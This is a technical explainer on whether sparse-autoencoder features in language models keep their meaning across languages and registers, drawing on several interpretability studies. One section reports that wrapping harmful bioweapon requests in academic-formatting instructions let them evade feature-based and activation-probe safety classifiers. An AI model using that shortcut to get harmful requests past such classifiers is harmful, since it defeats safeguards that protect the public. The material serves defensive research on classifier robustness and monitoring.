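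The results below are for the base version of Gemma 2 9B. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of toxic texts the classifier finds with the share of the texts it flags that are actually toxic. The last column converts each Jaccard overlap into a number of shared features.

| Test language | F1, trained on English | F1, trained on the same language | Jaccard overlap with English | Features shared, out of 20 |
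|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 | 7.7 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 | 7.0 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 | 2.3 |

The English classifier worked fairly well in Russian, even though most of the top 20 features differed between the two languages. With the instruction-tuned model included, the overlaps ranged from 0.06 to 0.26.

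A classifier can transfer even when the lists barely overlap, for two reasons. First, it adds up evidence from the whole dictionary of at least 16,000 features, so the top 20 may account for only part of its decision. Second, the lists only include the highest-ranked features, and a feature can fall in rank while remaining useful. Suppose a feature for insults ranks fifth in English. In Russian it may respond to insults just as well but rank sixtieth, because features for particular Russian swear words predict toxicity better. It then drops off the Russian list, but the English classifier still benefits from it on Russian text.

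The overlaps are also larger than expected by chance. The lists share between two and eight features, while random lists this short would almost never share any. In both versions of the model, transfer was best where the overlap was highest and worst where it was lowest. But four languages are too few to establish a pattern, and Chinese was the hardest language even when classifiers were trained and tested on the same language.

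When Gallifant and colleagues used English translations of the texts, the F1 scores changed by no more than 0.003. If the English classifier's scores had fallen because its features don't respond to Chinese, translating the Chinese texts should have raised them. The datasets may instead contain different kinds of toxic comment, or their annotators may have judged toxicity differently, in which case the task changed along with the language. Translation could also have softened the insults, cancelling out any gain.

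The study therefore shows that a classifier based on a set of features can transfer from one language to another. It doesn't show which features make this possible, because the researchers didn't test them one at a time. They also didn't test transfer between registers, but they list a shift from formal to informal text among the tests for future work.

### When academic style counts as harmless

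In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic used features to train classifiers to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. One test set contained prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The feature-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for a probe on the raw activations. The researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

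Another example is closer to a change of register. The raw-activation probe classified a student's question about pneumonia differently when it was written in text-message spelling than when it was written in standard English. The feature-based classifier correctly classified both versions as harmless. This is encouraging, but it is only one prompt.

One feature fired on instructions about the format of a publication, such as a word count or italic headings, and the classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. In three of the synthetic datasets, it fired on 10 to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless. To test its effect, the researchers took 300 harmful prompts from the training data and added each of three requests for academic formatting, such as an abstract of no more than 150 words. Both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 new prompts as harmless. Adding polite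 thanks, which analysis of the raw activations had suggested as a weakness, had far less effect.

The formatting feature is probably close to a context detector, because it responds to how the requested text should look rather than what it is about. The classifiers had learned to associate academic formatting with safety, so a harmful request in that format got past them. An ordinary transfer test could have missed this. Removing the feature and retraining made the classifier worse on the same three synthetic datasets but made no difference on the dataset of human prompts, which shows that the synthetic datasets shared the shortcut. The translated prompts were among the three, so the shortcut may have contributed to the AUC of 0.96.

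The comparison with raw activations may also have favoured features. Bricken and colleagues took the highest value of each feature and each raw activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues say this suits features better, because a single raw activation rarely means anything. On 60 of their own datasets, classifiers that used the highest feature values beat last-token methods 19.6% of the time. When they added a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and let both feature and raw-activation methods choose between one token and many, the figure fell to 8.7%.

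### Taking labels to other medical texts

A transfer test can also start from a feature's label and use it to predict where the feature will fire. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) did this for medical search in *Explanations that Transfer*. They trained an SAE on the single vector that a search system produces for each text, instead of on a language model's activations at each token. Their training texts came from CURE, a collection of academic biomedical passages and clinical questions. One language model labeled each feature using only CURE texts, and a second used the label to estimate the probability that the feature was active on a new text.

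The researchers reused the labels unchanged on five other collections. These are the average AUCs for their main SAE, which activates 64 of its 3,072 features on each text.

| Collection | Kind of text | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Academic biomedical writing | 0.739 |
| MIRIAD | Academic biomedical writing | 0.677 |
| NFCorpus | Mostly academic writing, with questions on nutrition | 0.635 |
| Medical Sciences | Questions from a public forum, web pages and Wikipedia | 0.651 |
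| Bioinformatics | The same | 0.649 |
| Biology | The same | 0.620 |

The labels predicted activity better than chance on every other collection, but less well than on CURE. Register seems to explain little of the drop. The average is 0.656 for the two other academic collections, MIRIAD and NFCorpus, and 0.640 for the three that draw on forums and Wikipedia. Most of the drop therefore appears even when the new texts are academic, like those in CURE. Without MIRIAD and NFCorpus, the whole drop might have looked like an effect of register.

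The collections also differ in topic, which could be hiding a larger effect of register. The SAE was trained on CURE too, so the loss may come from the features as well as the labels. All the questions are in English, so the study gives no evidence about other languages.

The scores also depend on the model making the predictions, which gave a probability of 0.1 or less in 76% of cases. Five medical experts did better in a small check, where their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. However, Bouchacourt and Brison had drawn the features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so this result does not estimate accuracy for typical features.

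One of their search examples shows a possible miss within a single register. The query is about the laboratory monitoring newborns need when they take retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. A relevant academic passage lists the blood tests and their timing but never uses the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". The features labelled "laboratory" and "surveillance" were both inactive on it. These features may depend on those words, as an eviction feature might depend on the word "evict". But most of the passage is about survival in a rare skin disease, and the SAE allows only 64 active features per text, so stronger features may have displaced them.

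## Whether a feature does the same work in each language

The same feature can activate on an English sentence and a French one even though the model's later layers use it only in the English one. Hit and false-alarm rates can't show this, because they record only whether the feature activates. To find out what a feature does, researchers change its value and see how the model's output changes. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, or something close to it, in several languages, but none compared registers.

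### Ablation and patching

Ablation sets a feature to zero. If the feature has value $z_i$ at a token and its direction is $d_i$, the researcher subtracts its contribution from the activations $x$ and lets the model carry on:

$$x' = x - z_i d_i$$

Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns in English and French. After "The parents near the cars", a model should predict "were". If ablating the feature makes "was" more likely, the model was using it to choose the verb. If ablating it in the equivalent French sentence doesn't change the verb prediction, the model may use the feature this way only in English.

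Patching copies a feature's value from one run of the model (the donor) into another (the recipient):

$$x' = x + \big(z_i^{\text{donor}} - z_i^{\text{recipient}}\big)\, d_i$$

Ablation tests whether the model's prediction depends on a feature, while patching tests whether the feature's value from one text has the same effect in another. To patch the plural feature, a researcher could take its value from the French sentence and insert it while the model processes "The parent near the cars". If "were" then becomes more likely, the French value has the same effect in English.

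### Number, gender and tense in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that represent grammatical concepts such as plural number, feminine gender and past tense. They compared Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mainly on English, with Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They found the features as follows:

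1. For each concept and language, they trained a linear probe to recognise the concept in sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection that marks the grammar of every word. The probe used the model's activations at layer 16, the middle layer, added up over the sentence.
2. They trained an SAE on the same layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.
3. They estimated how much each SAE feature affected each probe's output, and kept the 32 most influential features for each concept and language.
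4. They called a feature multilingual if it made the list for at least two languages.

Measuring every feature's effect exactly would take a separate run for each, so the third step used an approximation called attribution patching. If $m$ is the probe's output, the effect of changing feature $i$ from one value to another is roughly the slope of $m$ multiplied by the size of the change:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,\big(z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}}\big)$$

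To make this more accurate, the researchers calculated the slope at ten points between the two values.

The lists for a single concept overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Multilingual features for different concepts overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so most of them weren't responding to grammar in general. The features for singular and masculine overlapped more, at 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both in the same word, as French does in "il".

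When the researchers then ablated the multilingual features, the probes' average performance in Llama 3 fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered the average to 64%. The researchers also ablated the features on only one language's list, and concluded from the comparison that the probes rely mainly on shared features.

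The top quarter of features were ranked partly by how strongly they affected the probes, as well as by how many languages they appeared in, so removing them should do a lot of damage. A bigger limitation is that the probes aren't part of the model. The ablations show that one direction carries information about plurals in many languages, but the model may not use that direction when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the model's output.

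Their translation experiment tested the model's own output. They had Llama 3 translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they changed one feature for number, gender or tense. They left out gender for Turkish, which doesn't mark it. For each concept, they chose a multilingual feature whose activations were easy to interpret and set it to a multiple of its highest normal value. They changed the feature only at the last token of each generation step.

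They ran 64 examples for each setting and used the probes to judge the finished translations. Changing a single feature often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, for example, or replaced "she" with "he", but for some concepts it often wasn't enough. Grammatical concepts other than the targeted one rarely changed, so the features were fairly specific.

This is better evidence that a feature does the same work in several languages, because the change affected text the model wrote. But when the researchers replaced their simple test sentences with ordinary ones from FLORES, they had to adjust the strength of the change for each concept and language, and some outputs became nonsense. A feature set far above its normal range may also affect the model differently than it does at its usual values.

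### Swapping features between solutions to the same problem

A more direct test is to exchange the values of features that fire in both languages. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) did this with school maths problems in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Five small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, attempted each problem separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 of the original 250.

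They trained two SAEs on each of 78 layers across the five models. One was an ordinary top-k SAE with $k = 128$. The other, the geometry-invariant SAE, had the same design but an extra term in its training objective that rewards similar features for the same problem. If $s_{ij}$ measures how similar the features are for activations $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ is the set of other activations from the same problem as $i$, this term is, apart from a small constant,

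$$L_{\text{same}} = -\,\text{average over } i \text{ of } \ln \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Training lowers this number by making activations from the same problem more similar to each other than to activations from other problems. $P_i$ includes other tokens of the same solution as well as solutions in other languages, so training can lower the number somewhat without making activations from different languages more similar.

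For the swap, Bogdanov and Huang took solutions to one problem in two languages and found the features active in both at matching distances from the end. They replaced the recipient's values for those features with the donor's, left everything else alone and let the model continue. They then measured how much its prediction of the next token had changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ before the swap and $q(t)$ is its probability afterwards,

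$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the model gave one token 90% and another 10%, and the swap made both 50%, the divergence would be 0.37. Because some SAEs have more shared features to swap than others, the researchers divided the average KL by the average number of shared features. A lower score means the features are more interchangeable.

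Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same items, and is 1 for a perfect match. By this measure, the geometry-invariant SAE made the languages' features more similar at nearly every layer, but the swaps became less disruptive at only 39 of the 78 layers.

| Model | Active features shared, ordinary SAE | Active features shared, geometry-invariant SAE | Rise in CKA | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
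|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest rise in similarity but improved on fewer than half its layers. Gemma's results are the clearest evidence against relying on shared firing. With the ordinary SAE, about 90% of its active features were the same in both languages, yet swapping their values changed the model's most likely next token in 18 to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Much of this overlap was also unrelated to the specific problem, because Gemma's solutions to different problems shared about as many features.

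Two controls show that the swapped values carry some information about the problem. The researchers repeated some of the swaps with a donor that was solving a different problem, and with the shared features' values shuffled among themselves. Both were usually more disruptive than the real swap. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, the disruption scores were 0.0088 for the same problem, 0.0114 for a different one and 0.0127 for shuffled values. A donor solving the same problem was only 23% less disruptive than one solving a different problem.

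The verdicts on particular models are less certain than the table suggests. Bogdanov and Huang trained the SAEs on rescaled activations but used unscaled ones during the swaps. When they rescaled the activations for six representative layers, the verdict reversed for three of them. The verdict held for both Qwen layers, but the check produced no usable swaps for Gemma.

Some of Qwen's improvement may also come from worse SAEs. The swap doesn't change what the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it changes less when the SAE captures less of the activations. In the smaller Qwen model, reconstruction error more than tripled at layers 16 and 19. The KL score fell by over 90% at those layers, but by less than half at layers 17 and 18.

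The most consistently shared features had little to do with arithmetic. Some fired on the full stop after the answer, others at the start of a step, and one on the verb introducing the answer ("ist" in German, "es" in Spanish). An interchangeable feature for "the answer comes next" does the same work in several languages, but it doesn't show that the models share features for the reasoning itself.

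### The answer depends on the layer

Copying a model's activations from one run into another at one layer can change the language of the output, while copying them one layer later also changes its content. Qian and Scherrer (2026) showed this in *Language Defaults Before Content* by patching all of a model's activations at one token, not just one feature. They looked for sentences that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

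The donor was either the same sentence, a different sentence or the average of all the good runs. A difference between the first two would show that the patch had transferred the sentence's content. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the results changed at three points:

- At layer 16, every kind of donor from a run into English switched most of the outputs to English. The sentence made no difference, so the patch was transferring a language and not a meaning.
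- At layer 17, the correct sentence began to work better than the others. In a separate reading test, patching from the same question in another language raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. A donor from a different question left it at 26%, about what guessing would give.
- At about layer 24, patches could begin to change one closely related language into another, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk. Even then, no more than about one output in eight switched.

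Two other models went through the same stages in the same order, but at different depths.

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English in Gemma with SAE features. Patching all the activations switched 76 to 97% of outputs to English, but when they removed and added three to seven hand-checked features per layer, only 0 to 5% were in English, the same as with no change. At layers 24 and 25, fifty features captured over 90% of the difference between related languages, yet changing the selected features didn't switch the output either. This second result is weak evidence against the features, because patching all the activations hardly worked there. Still,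 it shows that a feature can clearly distinguish Swedish from Norwegian without controlling which one the model writes.

The best layer also depends on what the researcher wants to change. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, steered the output language of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each of 21 languages, they averaged the SAE's feature values over text in that language, subtracted the average for the other languages and added the result while the model generated text. They expected this to work best where the languages have a lot in common but are still distinct. To find such layers, they calculated how strongly the 21 language vectors correlate with one another. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, starting with the largest, the two quantities are

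$$\text{shared} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{distinct} = 1 - \text{shared}$$

The rule picks layers where both are close to 0.5, which were around layers 13 to 15 in Llama and 14 and 23 in Gemma. Steering into a language other than the prompt's did work best near these layers. The Llama layers match the depth at which Qian and Scherrer found the switch to English and the start of content in the same model. But when the prompt was already in the target language, steering in Llama kept improving with depth, and steering in Gemma worked best in earlier layers.

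Al Ghussin and colleagues also compared SAEs trained only on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text across 21 languages. The multilingual SAEs steered Gemma better on every measure, though the gains for Llama were smaller. An English-trained SAE may therefore make a model's features look less useful in other languages than they are.

These results limit how far Brinkmann and colleagues' findings generalize, since they tested one layer, using an SAE trained on mostly English text. Their features may have less effect in other languages at layer 5 or 28. A researcher who finds that a feature has no effect in Hindi should repeat the test at several layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept there.

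### Why an ablation or a swap can mislead

Other features can compensate for an ablated one. If a model represents the concept of eviction with three features, removing one may change nothing because the other two still carry the information. Deng and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed two French features together. Qian and Scherrer similarly warn that, in patching, a signal that seems absent at one token may be present at other tokens or spread over several layers.

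Compensation is a particular problem when comparing languages. Suppose a model has two backup features for eviction in English and none in Hindi. Ablating the main feature would make the model perform much worse in Hindi but barely affect it in English, even though the feature does the same job in both. Ablating all the features that respond to the concept gives a fairer comparison, provided the researcher can find them all.

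A different problem with patching is that an activation value that is normal in one language may be unnatural in another. If a feature usually reaches 12 on English texts about evictions but only 3 on Hindi ones, inserting 12 into a Hindi text could disrupt the model even if both values represent the same thing. One remedy is to convert the value first, so that a typical English activation becomes a typical Hindi one.

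It also helps to compare a swap between languages with a swap between two different texts in the same language. Bogdanov and Huang had only one solution per problem in each language, so their same-language control copied values from a solution into itself and always gave a KL of zero. Two German solutions to one problem would also differ in wording and in what happens at each token, so swapping features between them would disrupt the model to some extent. Without measuring that disruption, it isn't clear how much of the disruption from swapping between German and French comes from the change of language.

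### Swapping a feature between a statute and a novel

The same method could test whether an eviction feature has the same effect in two registers. The test needs two matched eviction passages, one from a statute and one from a novel, and a version of each in which the tenant owes rent but stays. It also needs a second eviction passage from the novel. Each passage ends with the same question, "Is this about someone losing their home? Answer:", so that the researcher can change the feature at the same final token.

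The first step is to ablate the feature in both passages that contain an eviction and see whether "yes" becomes less likely. The second is to patch the feature's value into the version of the novel without an eviction. These invented figures show two possible results.

| Donor | Probability of "yes" if the feature does the same work | Probability of "yes" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
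| Second extract from the novel, with an eviction | 60% | 60% |
| Statute with an eviction | 55% | 8% |
| Statute without an eviction | 5% | 5% |

The third row can be interpreted only if the second row raises the probability. If even another extract from the novel doesn't raise it, the feature is too weak, or the layer is wrong, to test anything. The last row checks that legal style alone doesn't produce a "yes". If the statute with an eviction doesn't raise the probability, the researcher should check whether its value is outside the feature's normal range in fiction, and then repeat the swap in the other direction, from the novel to the statute.

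None of the four studies made this swap, and neither did the LessWrong series, which removed features for formal English but didn't exchange values between two versions of a passage.

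## Why a feature stays silent when the concept is present

If an eviction feature doesn't fire on a statute about eviction, the model may have failed to represent the concept, but the fault may also lie in the SAE or in the test. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn against treating an inactive feature as missing information. There are four main explanations:

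- The SAE has divided the concept among several features.
- The SAE's training text contained too little legal writing for it to learn this form of the concept.
- The model itself represents the concept weakly, or differently, in statutes.
- The researcher looked at the wrong token, or the feature only just missed its threshold.

Weak representation is the only one of the four explanations in which the cause lies in the model rather than in the interpretability tool. Most of the evidence comes from English text and from comparisons between languages or subjects. The closest to a comparison between registers uses UN debates.

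### When a narrower feature takes over

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with two features for words starting with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. An SAE could likewise split "contract" into employment contracts and leases, or into contracts in news and contracts in legislation. Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the resulting features, because each has an accurate, narrower label.

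Feature absorption is harder to notice. A "contract" feature still fires on most contracts, but it stops firing on leases because a "lease contract" feature takes over. Suppose the model represents a lease contract as $c + l$, where $c$ is the direction for contracts and $l$ is whatever distinguishes leases from other contracts. An SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

- It has a feature for $c$ and another for $l$, and both fire.
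- It has a feature for $c + l$, which fires alone.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for every active feature:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

Both solutions reconstruct the lease perfectly, but the first has a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$ and the second a penalty of $\lambda$. Training therefore favours an SAE whose "contract" feature does not activate on leases.

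Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data, where they knew the true features because they had chosen them. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and another in 5%. The SAE recovered both when they occurred independently. When the rarer feature occurred only alongside the more common one, the SAE's version of the more common feature went silent whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs where it should have fired. The more common feature was just as strong in those inputs, so the error came from the SAE.

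They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words that start with S was silent on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could detect the S. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's direction as the "starts with S" feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on whether the model named the right letter. When the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared, so the model was using that part to identify the first letter.

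Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, but the task was to name the first letter of a single word. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) object in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that letter tests are not useful for measuring absorption of the concepts in a specialist domain. It isn't known how often absorption keeps a "contract" feature from firing on leases.

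Absorption can look like an effect of register. Suppose a "contract" feature fires on every contract except leases, and leases make up 10% of the contracts in a news corpus and 60% of those in a corpus of housing law. The feature's hit rate is then 90% on news and 40% on housing law, even though it responds to each kind of contract the same way in both. Matched texts prevent this confusion because both versions describe the same contract.

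To check for absorption, a researcher looks for features that fire on the missed texts but not on matched texts without the concept. A feature that fires on leases may be responding to tenants or rent, so the researcher then uses the two ablations to determine whether it carries the concept.

To test for splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. With the letter L, the F1 score jumped when they added the second feature, because each feature covered only one form of the letter. Someone testing "contract" could do the same with a mixture of news and statutes. If adding the second feature makes the score jump, and that feature fires mainly on contracts in statutes, the SAE has split the concept by register.

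### When the SAE's training text had little of this kind

An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training assigns them to the patterns that reduce its error most, which are usually the common ones. O'Neill and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when Templeton and colleagues asked it to, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in an SAE with 34 million features. An SAE trained mostly on web pages may similarly have a feature for eviction as newspapers describe it but none for eviction as legislation describes it.

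Published quality scores may not reveal such gaps. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Unless noted otherwise, it evaluates the SAEs on the same mixture of text used to train them. A score averaged over that mixture doesn't show how well an SAE handles statutes.

Scores for separate sources are more useful. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE on educational web pages, using activations from the model Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured how much of the variance in the activations it explained on other texts. If $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector, this is

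$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers then trained a second, smaller SAE for each new kind of text. It learned to rebuild the first SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$, rather than $x$ itself, and they added its output to $\hat{x}$. They call this boosting. It adds 1,024 features and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the old labels still apply.

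| Text | Original SAE | With 1,024 added features |
|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| German | 0.559 | 0.733 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 |

The original SAE scored 0.719 on ordinary web text. Its score fell by only 0.026 on UN debates, which are formal diplomatic speech, compared with 0.148 on chemistry and 0.264 on Russian. This suggests that a formal register alone doesn't lower the score much, but the debates represent only one register, and their subject matter also differs from that of the web pages.

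The loss on Russian isn't inevitable either. With a publicly available SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.672 on general text and 0.657 on Russian. Both the model and the SAE differ from the Qwen case, so the comparison doesn't show which of them explains the different result.

Some of the improvement from boosting probably comes from having more features of any kind. After boosting, the score on UN debates was higher than the score on the web text the SAE was trained on, which is hard to explain by gaps in the SAE's training data. A useful control would be to add 1,024 features trained on more web text and measure how much the score on UN debates rises. Still, some of the added features look new. One is about oxygen in chemistry, and the three closest features in the original SAE concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk.

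Training an SAE on one domain from the start is the more drastic option. O'Neill and colleagues did this for two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of clinical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. Their error was also harder to predict linearly from the activations, which suggests that they missed fewer directions. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the Gemma Scope features the paper lists for comparison include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

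About 94% of the SAEs' training examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the SAEs may have learned the language of exams as well as that of medicine. A feature for fractures, for example, might not fire on a doctor's notes. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers specialised SAEs, which improve access to rare concepts by changing the training texts and how heavily training weights errors.

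O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment involving a change closer to register. SAEs trained on a model's general training text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat did.

A much higher reconstruction error on statutes than on news suggests that the SAE lacks features for statutes, but a similar error doesn't show that it has the feature you need. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference's, but in one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 29% of features closely matched a feature in the reference, and with 5 million tokens only 2% did.

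A linear probe gives a more specific answer. A researcher can train one probe to recognise eviction from the activations $x$ and another from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If only the first works, the SAE has lost the concept. If both work, some of its features carry the concept, even if the one labelled "eviction" doesn't. More data would fix a lost concept but perhaps not a mislabelled or silent feature, since Ghosh and colleagues found that it didn't consistently reduce absorption.

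### When the model represents the concept weakly

A model trained on few statutes may not represent eviction clearly when it processes a statute about it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly for registers. Karne suggested that features miss more in Serbian because the model's training data contained little of it, but an SAE's training data often contains little of the same kinds of text. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, trained their SAEs on the kind of text that Google used to train the first Gemma models. If a feature misses more in a rare kind of text, the rarity could have affected the model, the SAE or both.

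A linear probe on the full activations can distinguish these cases, because it doesn't depend on the SAE. It should be trained on some of the statutes and tested on others, because a probe with $D$ weights and an offset can usually separate up to $D + 1$ training texts perfectly, even when the labels are random. If the probe works on the new texts, the information is in the activations and the problem is in the SAE or the test. If it fails, the model may represent the concept weakly, but the probe may also have had too few examples, or the information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that no linear probe can read.

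Asking the model about the text is a useful second check. If it correctly answers whether the statute allows a landlord to remove a tenant, it has the information somewhere, even if the probe doesn't find it.

The model may also represent the concept clearly but along a different direction. A researcher can test this by applying a probe trained on news to statutes. If it works, the two registers probably share a direction, so an eviction feature aligned with it should have fired. If it fails but a probe trained on statutes succeeds, the feature's silence may accurately reflect how the model represents the concept, or the first probe may only have learned a quirk of the news reports.

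Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that the SAE, rather than Qwen, causes the silence on Russian. After boosting, the SAE explained as much of the variance on Russian as on web text, so Qwen's activations on Russian are no harder to break into features than its activations on web text. But explained variance is averaged over the whole text, so it doesn't show how well Qwen represents any one concept.

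### When the test misses the feature

A feature can respond only after the model has read enough to recognise the concept. In "The landlord evicted the family", that happens at the third word. In "the landlord may recover possession of the dwelling", it may not happen until the last word, because "recover possession" could also refer to a stolen car. A test that checks the same position in every text will favour some registers over others. Recording the feature's value at every token shows whether it fired elsewhere, but texts without the concept then need to be recorded the same way.

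Tokenisation can also cause a feature to miss a concept. Some statutes print headings in capitals, and a model may split "EVICTION" into different tokens from "eviction". The separate features for capital and lowercase L show that an SAE can treat the two forms differently. Rerunning the heading in lowercase is an easy check.

A feature may also come close to its threshold without crossing it. Each JumpReLU threshold is learned from the SAE's training text, so it may be too high for a register in which the feature's values are usually lower. One can check this by comparing the value before the threshold, $a_i$, on statutes with and without the concept. If it is consistently higher on those with the concept, the feature is responding to the concept, but the threshold sets its output to zero.

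In a top-k SAE, the comparison should also record the smallest value that was kept. The encoder can also be wrong. It calculates all the values in one pass, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this can give a worse solution than searching for the best combination of features for each input separately. A search might therefore activate a feature that the encoder missed, although a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that its features are the intended ones.

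### Combining the checks

The table shows what to expect when a feature is silent on statutes about eviction. Both probes are trained and tested on statutes.

| Cause | Probe on activations | Probe on SAE's reconstruction | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE divides the concept | Works | Works | A related feature fires, and ablating it weakens the concept |
| The SAE lacks this form of the concept | Works | Fails | A feature trained on statutes fires |
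| The model represents the concept weakly | Fails | Fails | The model also answers questions about the statute badly |
| The test uses the wrong token | Fails there but works at another token | The same | The feature fires at the other token |
| The value just misses the threshold | Works | May fail | $a_i$ is higher on statutes with the concept |

More than one cause can apply at once. For example, an SAE trained on few statutes may also have badly set thresholds for them.

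When a feature used as a monitor stays silent, the remedy depends on the cause. If the SAE has split the concept across several features, monitoring them together may be enough. If the SAE has no feature for the concept, it needs new features, or the monitor can use a probe instead. If the model represents the concept weakly, none of these remedies will help much.

### How much changes when the register stays the same

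Before attributing a miss to register, a researcher needs to know how often features change for other reasons, such as the SAE's random starting values. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only those values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature within about 45 degrees of its direction.

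On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, while about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features tended to fire less often and to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels but in only 11% of the labels of stable features. Removing unstable features did little damage to the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions. But they covered much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, so they weren't pure noise. Each SAE seems to divide that region differently.

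A good label doesn't guarantee a stable feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but few features reappeared from one SAE to another. This is a reason to repeat a register test on a second SAE trained from a different starting point. If the matching feature fires on the statutes, the first result was specific to that SAE. If it is also silent, the cause may still be the SAE, because the shared training objective favors absorbing "contract" into "lease contract".

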